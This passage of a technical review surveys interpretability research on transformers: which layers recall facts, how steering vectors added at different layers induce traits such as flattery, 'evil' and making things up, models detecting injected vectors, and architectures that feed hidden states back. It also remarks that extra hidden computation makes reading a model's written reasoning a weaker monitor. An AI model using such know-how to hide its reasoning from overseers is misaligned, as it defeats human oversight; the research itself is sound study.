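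Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, by contrast, froze all earlier tokens, including the words that express the relation. For capitals, nearly all answers were preserved only when freezing began at about layer 15 of 32 or later. An average of each prompt's lowest successful layer will be lower than the layer at which nearly all prompts succeed. Some of the 2,000 answers may also have relied on shortcuts, such as the sound of a name.

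### Searching for a minimal set of layers

The model may not need every layer below the freezing point. To find out which ones it needs, Hochman and colleagues ran the Merkel prompt but let only selected layers process the states of the subject's tokens. Each selected layer received the output of the previous selected one. At the skipped layers, those tokens held states from a second prompt with a different answer, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", so later tokens that attended to the subject there read the states for Gates instead of Merkel. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers.

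The search starts from the embedding and jumps as far up as it can without changing the answer, then repeats this from the new layer. In their worked example, the state was complete at layer 9. Jumping from the embedding to layer 5 changed the answer to "English", but jumping to layer 4 did not, so the search moved to layer 4 and from there jumped to layer 8. They call the result a minimal path.

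They then repeated the search without requiring the path to end by the freezing point, which often produced a different path:

| Average or share | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Primary path: length, including the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Primary path: last layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
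| Alternative path: length, including the embedding | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Alternative path: last layer | 13.93 | 18.06 |

Paths this long are good evidence that no single layer retrieves the fact on its own. The evidence that paths skip layers is weaker for Llama, where two thirds of the primary paths are an unbroken block of layers starting at the bottom. Some layers in a path may supply the fact, while others only prepare the subject's state or turn the result into a form that later tokens can use.

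Alternative paths suggest that several sets of layers can produce the same answer. In about a third of the prompts, joining the lower part of a primary path to the upper part of an alternative one still gave the right answer. But an alternative path only has to differ from the primary one, so the two may share layers. The 80% figure therefore doesn't mean that the model has two separate copies of four out of five facts.

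Hochman and colleagues point out that a greedy search misses many combinations, so there may be more redundancy than they found. They also don't know whether a model uses the alternative paths in ordinary runs. These paths might be left over from training and work only when an experimenter blocks the usual one.

The location of the paths also depends on the experiment. When the skipped layers held a frozen copy of Merkel's state instead of states about Gates, the primary paths hardly changed, but the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.73 on average, almost four layers higher than before. The researchers suspect that the conflicting information about Gates had made the model find the answer at an earlier layer.

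### Necessary but often not sufficient

A complete state should be enough to produce the answer if later tokens need nothing else from the subject. Hochman and colleagues tested this in four ways, again replacing states with those from the other prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that the model failed to answer correctly.

| States at the subject's tokens | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
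|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal path, then the other subject above it | 99.50% | 94.95% | 99.40% | 94.35% |
| Complete state above the path, the other subject below | 44.50% | 76.60% | 56.05% | 76.85% |
| Complete state on the path and above it, the other subject at skipped layers | 34.45% | 48.25% | 53.20% | 64.55% |
| Complete state at every layer | 37.00% | 61.95% | 62.65% | 78.65% |

The first row shows that the model needs the correct subject above the end of the path, so later tokens have evidently not finished reading it by then. In the second row, the complete state is available at all higher layers, but Llama still fails on 44.5% of the primary paths and Qwen on 56.05%.

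The failures may occur because later tokens also read the subject's states at lower layers, or because those tokens copy misleading information about the other subject. The test in the last row removes the other subject completely, and the failure rates remain high. But it also gives the lowest layers a state from a higher layer, which they never receive in an ordinary run. Neither test cleanly shows whether missing information or interference causes the failures.

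Another experiment supports the first explanation. The researchers replaced the input to a path layer with the other subject's states, so that later tokens read those states there, but restored the layer's correct output for the next step of the path. For half of the primary paths in Llama and 63.8% in Qwen, the model needed the correct input at at least one layer. Later tokens must therefore read the subject at some of these layers, before its state is complete.

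In about 15% of all paths, later tokens had to read the subject's column as early as layer 0, whose input is only the embedding. Hochman and colleagues did not expect this, since the answer could hardly be there yet. Later tokens may copy part of the name, and the model may then retrieve the fact in their columns. In that case, even a complete map of the subject's column would miss part of the process.

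### Does redundancy explain the mismatch?

Hochman and colleagues suggest that their results explain why tracing is a poor guide to editing. If the subject's state has to go through several transformations, an edit can succeed by changing any one of them, even in a layer that doesn't store the fact. The effect measured by tracing may peak at a layer where the contributions of several other layers have accumulated.

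This is plausible, but they did not edit any weights. Their explanation also doesn't easily explain why ROME worked in GPT-J at layers as high as 25 of 28. If GPT-J completes the subject's state as early as Llama does, layers that high no longer need to transform the subject. Overriding the running total would still work there, as long as some later token attends to the subject at a higher layer. The two explanations are compatible, and both predict that edits can succeed away from where tracing peaks.

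A researcher could separate the two explanations by editing the same fact at layers on its minimal path and at nearby layers outside it. If it matters whether an edit changes a necessary transformation, edits on the path should work better, especially on rephrased prompts. If overriding is enough, edits should work about equally well in both places.

### One fact, several questions

A storage location should also stay the same when the wording changes. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives examples where the traced layer changes with the wording. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, tracing pointed to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt. For the Space Needle, the traced layer moved from 18 to 14 when "is located in downtown" became "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". These are only a few examples, but they are a problem for anyone using a single trace to choose a layer.

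The weights involved can also depend on the format of the question, such as open-ended or multiple choice. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched for small sets of attention heads and MLP neurons that a model needs for one fact in one format. They tested OLMo-2-7B on the official languages of countries. Switching off a set lowered accuracy on its fact in its format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format, changed by no more than 8%.

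The search explicitly favoured sets that left the other formats intact, so the formats may also share some weights. Evidence from training also suggests some separation between the formats, though. In 47.9% of the cases tested in OLMo-3-7B, the model could already give a fact in one format and was competent in a second, yet did not give the fact in the second format by the time the researchers expected.

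Step-by-step reasoning partly made up for the loss. In Gemma-2-9B, switching off the set for a format reduced accuracy on the countries of landmarks by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the sets for other formats reduced accuracy more when the model reasoned first than when it answered directly, which suggests that reasoning lets the model use several sets.

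Elhelo and colleagues distinguish this from having interchangeable copies of a fact. If a model had a spare copy of the fact for the same format, losing one set should do little harm to direct answers. They do not determine how many sufficient sets a model has for one fact in one format.

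## Experiments that add a direction to states at different layers

Editing a weight matrix can change what a model outputs about one subject. To change how it responds on every subject, for example to make it flatter its users, researchers often add a "steering vector" to the hidden states while the model runs, without changing the weights. This method, called steering, adds to a state rather than replacing it as patching does. Researchers can steer at any layer, which gives them another way to compare layers.

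### How to build and add a steering vector

The usual recipe compares two sets of states. To make a vector for flattery at layer 16 of a 32-layer model, a researcher would:

1. Collect flattering and ordinary answers to the same questions.
2. Run the model on all of them and save the states of the answer tokens after layer 16.
3. Average the states in each set and subtract one average from the other.

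v = mean of h(i, 16) over flattering answers − mean of h(i, 16) over ordinary answers

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as the topics of the questions, cancels out. The vector v keeps every average difference between them, so if the flattering answers also contain more exclamation marks, v will partly encode exclamation marks.

To steer the model, the researcher adds the vector at the chosen layer and positions:

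h(i, l) ← h(i, l) + α v

The number α sets the strength. If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), then their difference v is (2, −1), and adding αv with α = 1.5 changes a state of (4, 4) to (7, 2.5). The output stays the same if α is too small and becomes nonsense if it is too large. Some researchers change the state only at the final position of the prompt, while others change it at every generated token, or at the prompt's tokens as well.

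### Where a prompt has its effect

An instruction such as "flatter the user" can produce the same behaviour as a steering vector. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how such an instruction changes the states at each layer. They ran the model on the same answer with and without the instruction and subtracted one set of states from the other. The difference at a given layer includes everything the instruction has contributed up to that layer. To isolate a single layer's contribution, they gave that layer the answer's states from the run with the instruction but blocked its attention to the instruction itself.

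The experiment covered three traits (evil, flattery and making things up) in three models. Some layers contributed a lot and others almost nothing. In 8 of the 9 combinations of trait and model, the layer used for steering was the last one with a high contribution or the one directly after it. The steering layer was 16 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B, 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and 16 or 20 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B, depending on the trait. The total effect of the instruction also began to level off around that layer.

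The match fits the two-factor account. A vector taken from a lower layer lacks part of what the instruction contributes, and a vector added much higher has few layers left to act on it. But 8 out of 9 overstates the evidence, because the pattern across layers was nearly the same for all three traits within a model, which makes the results closer to three independent cases than nine. Heyman and Vandeputte also chose the layer for Llama 3.2 3B themselves, while the other layers came from an earlier study that had found them most effective.

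The quality of the vector can matter as much as the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers adjusted the strength of each method until the answers were as coherent as those the model gave when instructed. A judge model then scored how strongly the answers showed the trait, from 0 to 100:

| Method | Trait score |
|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector at layer 16 | 30.2 |
| Vector trained to imitate the instruction's effect, at layer 16 | 51.1 |
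| The same kind of training, with a strength that varies by token, at layer 16 | 76.5 |
| Trained vectors at all layers, constant strength | 91.3 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 95.7 |

The score more than doubled while the layer stayed at 16. Varying the strength helps because an instruction changes some states much more than others, especially at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards the trait. A layer that looks poor for steering may therefore only have been tested with a poor vector.

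The best layer also depends on the property. For 26 instructions about format and language, Heyman and Vandeputte used the layers that had worked best in an earlier study. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the best layer was 16 for 21 of the instructions, but 29 for writing in capital letters. Capitals concern the form of the next token, which may be why a vector added so late still works.

### Removing the vectors from some layers

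In *PIVOT*, Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared groups of layers more directly. They steered Qwen3.5-9B, a 32-layer model, towards seven tutoring moves, such as giving a hint, stating the answer or asking how confident the student feels. For each move, they trained twelve vectors together, one for every second layer from 6 to 28, to make responses with that move more likely than responses with a different one. They applied the vectors at the final position of the prompt and at every generated token.

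They then left out four of the twelve vectors at a time and measured how often the model still made the intended move:

| Vectors left out | Effect on the seven moves |
|---|---|
| Layers 6 to 12 | Six moves became less frequent |
| Layers 14 to 20 | Three moves became less frequent |
| Layers 22 to 28 | None became less frequent, and one became more frequent |

Fawzi and colleagues call these groups early, middle and late, but by relative depth, three of the four "early" layers are middle layers. The result favours the lower part of the middle over the upper part. The test didn't include layers below 6.

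When vectors are trained together, some can become unnecessary because of the effects of the others, so the researchers also trained each group on its own. The late group still did much worse on most moves, while the early group came close to the full set on four of the seven. This is better evidence that steering works poorly from late layers, but it isn't conclusive, because the training penalized long vectors equally at every layer. States are usually longer in later layers, so a vector there has to be longer to make the same relative difference.

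Steering at layer 20 alone worked worse than steering at all twelve layers for every move, even when the researchers scaled up the single vector to match the combined size of the twelve. But this meant adding a vector several times larger than usual at one layer, which could itself disrupt the model. Heyman and Vandeputte's results support the same conclusion and avoid this problem, because they compared the methods at settings where the answers were similarly coherent.

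### Erasing the difference between two prompts

Another intervention gave the opposite order. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, asked why prompts with the same meaning can lead to different outputs. They put multiple-choice questions into differently worded templates and compared the log probability of the correct answer. In one experiment, they overwrote the state of one prompt with the state of the other at a chosen layer, then measured how far the result still was from the second prompt's own output. For Qwen1.5-4B, which has 40 layers, the averages on a set of science questions were:

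| Layer of the replacement | Remaining difference in log probability | The same as a ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 12 |
| 10 of 40 | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| 20 of 40 | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| 30 of 40 | 0.73 | 2.1 |

Liu and Chu tested eleven models on four sets of questions, and all of them showed the same order. Their method is a form of activation patching, though they call it activation steering, and what it shows depends on which positions they overwrote. They treat a prompt's state as a single vector from which the model predicts the next token, which suggests they overwrote only the final position. The results support this reading, because replacing the states at every position would have left no difference at any layer.

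If the experiment replaced only the final position, the difference has to disappear by the top layer. The new finding is how quickly it shrinks. A third of it is gone at a quarter of the depth, and 57% is gone at half.

Erasing a difference and adding a direction can work best at different layers because the later layers affect them in opposite ways. When Liu and Chu replace the final position's state at layer 10, the earlier positions still hold the first prompt, and the 30 remaining layers can copy its wording back into the final position. After a replacement at layer 30, only ten layers can do this. Erasure therefore works better when fewer layers remain to partly undo it.

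A steering vector depends on the layers after the one where it is added. Those layers have to turn a direction for flattery, for example, into words that suit the question, because the direction doesn't specify particular words. Attention in those layers also has to carry the vector's effect to later tokens. A vector added near the last layer can do little more than raise the scores of particular tokens. That may be enough to make the model write in capital letters, but it is a crude way to make it hint at something.

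The experiments also measure different outcomes. Liu and Chu checked the probability of one token, while Fawzi and colleagues had a judge model classify the whole response. Adding a direction at late layers could score well on the first measure and poorly on the second, even in the same model.

### Models that recover in mid-answer

The layers above an added vector can also counteract it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards topics unrelated to the question. They took most of their vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a hidden state into many features, each with its own direction. They added one such direction at every generated token and set its strength so that a judge model scored the first attempt at an answer about 30 out of 100.

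In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while the researchers steered it with a vector for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound explanation, although the vector was still active. The judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

Such recoveries are rare. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of its answers and improved in 3.8%, while four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. No model started again in 7,892 answers without steering. Vectors made from Wikipedia topics, without an autoencoder, led to recovery in 3.6% of answers, so the effect doesn't depend on how the researchers built the vector.

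Much of the effect comes from the text rather than from the altered states. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings to Llama-3.3-70B without steering, the model restarted its answer in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases and nearly always improved it. With steering, on the same questions, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases and improved in about half of those. The model can evidently notice the problem by reading what it has written, and the vector makes the problem harder to correct.

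McKenzie and colleagues also asked why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. On a separate scale, steered answers scored 8.7 when the model started from nothing and 30.4 when it continued an on-topic text. Text that followed the model's own corrections scored 54.5. They conclude that earlier on-topic words explain only about half of the improvement. But they selected the self-correction cases because the answer had improved, which favours those cases in this comparison.

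The steering layer could matter a lot. In Llama-3.3-70B, McKenzie and colleagues added the vectors after layer 33 of 80, although their autoencoder came from layer 50. They chose layer 33 because it gave better results, and acknowledge that this could introduce bias. They guess that adding a vector at a lower layer leaves more layers to correct it. In Gemma-2-27B, which has 46 layers, they tried layers 22 and 34 and kept 22 because recovery was more common there.

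The four smaller models received their vectors at 48% to 62% of their depth, so the higher rate in the largest one could partly reflect its lower steering layer. Steering Llama-3.3-70B at several layers, and choosing the strength separately for each, would show how much of the effect depends on depth.

### Models that report where a vector went in

A model can sometimes also answer questions about an added vector. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three models a prompt with ten labelled tokens. Without changing the text, they either added a vector to the state at one of these tokens or left all the states unchanged. The model had to give the label of the changed token or answer "none". The researchers looked only at the first token of the answer, so the model, unlike Llama-3.3-70B, could not detect the vector from its effect on what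 the model had already written.

Each vector stood for a concept. To compute it, Zou and colleagues took the final state for "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, then subtracted the average of such states for many English words. The models named the right token in 44% to 66% of cases, while random guessing among the ten tokens would give 10%. When nothing had changed, they correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of cases. Random vectors of the same length led to accuracy below 10%, so the size of the change can't explain the result. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that the models had located best in a separate calibration set, so these figures apply to favourable concepts.

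They then looked for the attention heads behind the answers by exchanging head outputs at the final position between runs with and without a vector. Different layers turned out to govern whether the model reports a change and where it places it:

| Model | Layers searched for heads that affect whether it reports a change | Layer of the heads that affect where |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (36 layers) | 17 to 23 | 24 |
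| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 13 to 16 | 17 |
| Gemma-3-12B (48 layers) | 21 to 28 | 29 |

Thirty-two heads in the lower range largely control whether the model reports a change. Restoring their normal outputs made the answer "none" much more common, even when the heads in the later layer still received location information. Only one or two heads in that later layer mattered for the reported location. When the two groups' outputs came from runs with vectors added at different tokens, the model named the token from the later heads' run in 38% to 40% of cases and the other token in at most 5%.

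The location result is better supported than the exact range of layers for detection. The researchers tested individual heads across the layers to find those involved in location. For detection, they searched only the layers below the point where the location became readable at the final position, so heads in other layers may also contribute.

The later heads attended more to the token after the changed one than to the changed token itself, so some of the information had moved to that next token before it reached the final position. Erasing the changed token's state just below the later heads might therefore leave the report intact.

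### Equal vectors are not equal changes

Comparing layers requires a rule for how strongly to steer at each one. States grow as layers add to them, and each layer rescales a state before using it, so the effect of an added vector depends on its length relative to the state's. For example, adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to a state of length 10 turns the state by about 27 degrees, but the same addition turns a state of length 50 by less than 6 degrees. Using the same vector length at every layer can therefore make higher layers look unresponsive just because the relative change there is small.

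Zou and colleagues avoid this by making the vector's length a fixed multiple of the length of the state it changes. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) instead multiply the vector by the average length of all states at the layer. That average can be misleading if it includes the very large state of the first token. If one state in 100 is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, the average is about 11 times the length of an ordinary state.

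Matching relative length still doesn't guarantee an equal effect. Liu and Chu's calculations show that a small change of a given length affects the output more in lower layers than in higher ones. A fairer comparison would set the strength by its effect on the text, as Heyman and Vandeputte do with coherence. Researchers could raise α at each layer until the text becomes equally incoherent, then compare how much of the intended behaviour appears.

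Another problem is that researchers can adopt a preference for the middle layers from earlier studies without testing it again. Dimakopoulos and colleagues steered only at the middle layer, because earlier studies had located factual recall there. Their vectors restored some facts that models had stopped giving after training on unfamiliar facts, so steering at the middle layer can work, but the experiment doesn't show that it works better than steering at other layers. Fawzi and colleagues also relied on earlier work, on Qwen models, when they chose layer 20 for their single-layer test.

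Choosing the layer with the best results and then reporting those same results also exaggerates the effect. Zou and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the layer and strength on one set of tokens and testing on another. But they analysed only one injection layer in each model, so their experiment can't show how the reports would change if the vector were added at a higher or lower layer.

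## Models trained with different connections or training signals

Most of the models described so far have the same wiring and were trained to predict the next token of ordinary text. In many of them, later tokens stop using earlier ones well below the top layer, and the upper layers have little effect on later tokens. The cause could be the wiring, the training signal or the kind of text, and experiments on trained models cannot easily separate the three. Researchers have therefore trained models that differ from the standard in one of these respects.

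### Where the training signal reaches

Training changes a model's weights to reduce its loss, which is a sum over positions. Let ℓ_j be the loss at position j, meaning the negative log probability of the token that actually comes next. The training signal at a hidden state is the derivative of the total loss with respect to that state:

signal at h(i, l) = Σ over j ≥ i of ∂ℓ_j / ∂h(i, l)

Positions before i contribute no terms because the causal mask stops them from attending to position i. In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", the training signal for the state of "Curie" after layer 16 of 32 has four terms, from the predictions of "was", "born", "in" and "Warsaw". The state after layer 32 gets only the term from "was" because no later position can attend to it, so training does not reward that state for containing Curie's birthplace.

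The state after layer 31 still gets all four terms, but three of them must pass through the one remaining attention layer. The training signal therefore favors specialization in the next token in the upper layers, but it doesn't fix the layer where that specialization starts.

A model also uses the same weights at every position. If recalling a person's country helps to predict the next word after some names, the same weights may recall it after other names too, where it is no help. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, therefore split the gradient of the weights into three parts for any chosen state:

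- **Direct:** from the prediction of the next token at that position, through the state.
- **Pre-cached:** from predictions at later positions that read the state through attention.
- **Shared:** from all paths that bypass the state.

The three parts add up to the whole gradient, so a researcher can remove one of them and train the model on the rest.

### Training without the signal from later tokens

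*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposed two explanations for why earlier states contain information that later tokens can use. Under "pre-caching", the model computes features that don't help at the current position but will help later. Under "breadcrumbs", the features most useful for the next token happen to be useful later as well.

To compare them, the researchers removed every term with j > i from the training signal, a method they call myopic training. Later positions still attend to earlier ones, but the gradient calculation treats the earlier states as fixed. If the myopic model ends up with a much higher loss than a normally trained one, pre-caching matters.

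They first tried this on an artificial task that rewards preparation. Each position n has a random number x_n and a switch that is on with probability p. The model has to output

- x_n if the switch is off,
- sin(10x_{n−1}) + sin(10x_{n−2}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10}) if it is on.

The sine of a position's own number is never useful at that position, but a two-layer model can compute it there in the first layer. The second layer then only has to add ten precomputed sines. Otherwise, the second layer has to compute all ten at once from the raw numbers.

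| Kind of training | Loss at p = 0.01 | Loss at p = 0.1 | Loss at p = 0.3 | Loss at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

These losses are divided by p, and a model that always outputs zero scores 1.26. The myopic models learned almost nothing about the sines. The ordinary ones computed them in advance even at p = 0.01, when there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will use a given value. Linear probes confirmed this by recovering the sine after the first layer but not from the embedding. Since x and sin(10x) are practically uncorrelated, the probes could not have computed the sine from x themselves.

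Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic, but reading the earlier states of the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one. The myopic model therefore gets 94% of the benefit, although its training never rewarded earlier states for being useful later. The third row is an estimate of how much preparing for later tokens worsens prediction at the current one. The loss was only 0.02 lower for a model that could leave all preparation to another model. Both results favour the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

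The difference between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in the Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues concluded that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models. But they started these runs from published checkpoints, whose original training had included the signal from later tokens. Myopic fine-tuning may have left in place some features that prepare for later tokens, which would make the measured difference too small. The texts were again only 64 tokens long, so the runs could not detect preparation for tokens further ahead than that.

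### Features that depend on the later signal

Rofin and colleagues trained very small models on simple children's stories and got a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. This difference is about six times as large as the one in GPT-2, so model size isn't the only factor. But probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in both kinds of model. The training signal from later tokens did contribute to a feature that tracks how far into the story a token is.

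In one of their artificial tasks, the first half of each sequence is random, and the second half repeats whichever tokens most often followed "A" in the first half. A model can solve this with two attention layers. In the first, each position records the token before it, and in the second, later positions look for tokens that came after an "A". The record doesn't help predict the next random token, and the myopic models, which were trained without the later signal, failed to learn the task.

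Recall of facts may have a similar structure. At the token "Curie", knowing her birthplace hardly helps the model predict "was", but it is essential three tokens later. If so, how the model gathers information in earlier columns depends partly on the pre-cached and shared parts of the gradient, even though much of what later tokens use would be there anyway.

The clearest result about depth comes from a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Only some squares affect which moves are legal next. Probes read these squares better than the others at every layer, and the gap grew with depth, which fits the prediction that upper layers specialize in the next token. During training, the direct part of the gradient helped the model represent only the relevant squares, while the pre-cached and shared parts also helped it represent the others.

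Retraining a large model in this way would be very expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used a substitute for Gemma 2 2B. They removed one feature at a time from a hidden state and calculated

Q = change in the predictions at later positions / change in the prediction of the next token

A high Q suggests that the feature serves later tokens. Features with a very high or very low Q were often about code or other formal text. The researchers also trained linear maps to predict tokens further ahead from a single state, and these maps relied less on features with a high Q. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, but it concerns only why future tokens are readable from a state. A feature can matter a great deal to later predictions without revealing which tokens are coming. Q also describes only the finished model, and a feature could have had a different role earlier in training.

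How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed the hidden states below the top layer into discrete codes and measured how much information the codes carried about later outputs. This information faded after the next few tokens for text generated from a formal grammar, but stayed comparatively high in models trained to find paths.

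Training can also make the last layer's states carry more information about later tokens. *LightMTP* (2026) adds a training objective in which these states help to predict several future tokens. Linear probes could then read those tokens more easily from the last layer, which suggests that its focus on the next token is partly a result of the training objective. Beyond a certain point, however, next-token prediction got worse, at least in models as small as these.

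### Feeding the top state back

A change of wiring can make the top state useful to later tokens. In the full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues, the input at position t combines the token's embedding e(t) with the top state of the previous position:

input(t) = (W_H · h(t−1, L)) ⊙ σ(W_G · e(t))

W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors element by element. The embedding determines what fraction of each number in the transformed top state is kept. Everything above the input works as in an ordinary transformer.

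This feedback makes training harder because each input depends on the finished computation at the position before it, so the model can no longer process a whole text in parallel. Wang and colleagues approximate the feedback with several parallel passes. The first pass is an ordinary run. For the second, they shift all top states one position to the right, combine them with the embeddings there, and run the whole model again. A third pass uses the top states from the second. With k passes, the model is trained on k − 1 steps of feedback.

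They trained models with 24 layers and one billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. The first 75% of training used ordinary single passes. When training included only one- and two-pass batches, the feedback became unstable if it ran for more steps than in training. Using three passes in 3% of the batches fixed this at 200 billion tokens but not at 400 billion, where using three passes throughout the last quarter of training did. That schedule takes 1.5 times the computation of ordinary training.

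After further training to follow instructions, the models had these scores on two sets of mathematics problems and two of programming tasks:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 400 billion tokens | 68.4 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 40.3 |
| Full-bandwidth, 400 billion, feedback off | 68.1 | 45.4 | 45.7 | 40.2 |
| Feedback during the answer | 70.7 | 49.0 | 46.4 | 41.4 |
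| Feedback during the prompt and the answer | 73.1 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 42.3 |
| Standard, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 41.9 |

Wang and colleagues report that their models match or approach standard models trained on roughly 1.5 times more tokens. In this table, the model with full feedback beats the standard model trained on a trillion tokens on three of the four tests. The comparison isn't exact, because the trillion-token run used larger batches and the model with full feedback had three passes per batch during the later training stages. Feedback made little difference on tests of writing and of following instructions.

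Comparing the same weights with feedback on and off is more informative. Turning feedback on raised the scores by 1 to 5 points, so the top states contain useful information that later tokens can't get from the ordinary connections, or at least can't recompute as well. With feedback off, the model did about as well as the standard one. An ordinary transformer therefore seems to lose something by not passing its top states to later tokens, but not very much on these tests.

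The top states in this model differ from those of an ordinary transformer because the gradient from each pass flows back into the top states of the pass before, giving them a training signal from later tokens. In a smaller experiment with 10 billion tokens, Wang and colleagues blocked this gradient but kept the feedback connection. The second pass still lowered the loss, but by much less. Much of the benefit therefore comes from training top states to be useful for later tokens.

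Probes show how the feedback changes the lowest states. In one test, the text sets a value of 0 or 1, continues with irrelevant operations, and ends in a colon. A probe on the input state at the colon identified the value no better than chance without feedback, but with 100% accuracy after one step of feedback. Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the model uses the value. They also warn that the extra hidden computation makes it harder to monitor a model by reading its written reasoning.

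### Sending back a middle state instead

If middle layers held the most useful information for later tokens, sending back a middle state should work better than sending back the top one. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *T²MLR*, tested this in models with 30 layers and 135 million parameters. They took the previous token's state after one layer and fed it into a lower layer at the current token:

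| Layers from entry to source | Average score on seven tests |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 42.83 |
| 1 to 30 | 43.36 |
| 5 to 26 | 43.73 |
| 9 to 22 | 44.01 |
| 13 to 18 | 44.14 |
| 15 to 16 | 42.89 |

The best version used only six middle layers, but it beat the version that spans all layers by less than a point. About 40% of its gain over the model without feedback comes from WinoGrande, a two-choice test on which that model scored 48%, below chance. The versions ranked differently on validation loss, which generally improved as the feedback spanned more layers, except in the widest and narrowest versions. After fine-tuning, the middle-layer versions also did better than the all-layer version on arithmetic and multi-step questions, which is better support for the idea.

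But each row changes both the layer that the state comes from and the layer it enters. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) varied only the source. Its 20-layer model has 1.3 billion parameters, and every layer can use the state from the previous token. The loss was 0.767 bits per byte of text without that state, 0.757 with a state from layer 8, 0.754 from layer 12, 0.756 from layer 16 and 0.755 from layer 20. The middle layer is nominally the best source, but the top layer gives more than 90% of the same improvement. When a state is trained to be useful at the next position, the layer it comes from seems to matter little.

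All these models learned to use the feedback during training, so they provide little evidence about how useful the hidden states of an ordinary model would be as feedback. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem by writing a hidden state from a deep layer back to a lower layer of a model with frozen weights.

Feedback can also reduce the number of layers a model needs. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron et al., 2026) compared models that used about the same computation per step, some with many layers and others with fewer, wider ones. In the puzzle game Sokoban, models that carried their top state to the next step did best with 2 to 4 layers. Without that connection, the models given the most computation per step were still improving at 16 layers. Small language models trained on about a billion tokens also needed fewer layers with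 feedback.

In the Sokoban experiments, probes at first found less complete plans in a two-layer model than in a four-layer one, but the two-layer model caught up within a few moves. When it ran out of layers at one step, it continued planning at the next. An ordinary transformer can do this only through the tokens it writes, so it has to do more of the work in the layers at a single token position.

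### Growing a model from the middle

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that a plain transformer trained to predict the next token need not make weak use of its upper layers. The models start with four layers. After a stage of training, the researchers copy four layers from the middle, insert the copies there, and continue training. They repeat this until the model reaches its full depth, which is 24 layers in the 1.7-billion-parameter version. The only difference from an ordinary model is that layers are added during training. The final connections, the data and the training signal are the same.

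They used two versions of this method. MIDAS, from earlier research, copies the middle block of four, and their own variant, LIDAS, copies the layers around the exact middle. Models grown with either version used their later layers more than the ordinary model did. On a task about variable assignments, measurements with the tuned lens showed that the ordinary model had nearly reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping later layers also disturbed the computation at future tokens more in the grown models. The architecture still prevents the top state from reaching later tokens, but the layers below it evidently need not have such a weak influence.

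Growth also gave the middle layers a repeating structure. Their attention outputs followed a pattern that repeated every four layers, the size of the copied blocks. Swapping neighbouring blocks of four middle layers harmed the grown model much less than the ordinary one. Reversing the order of four layers did more harm than swapping blocks, especially when the four layers crossed the boundary between two blocks. So how well a model tolerates reordered layers depends partly on how it was built up in training.

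The 1.7-billion-parameter models had these results:

| Training method | Validation loss | Math word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| LN-Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

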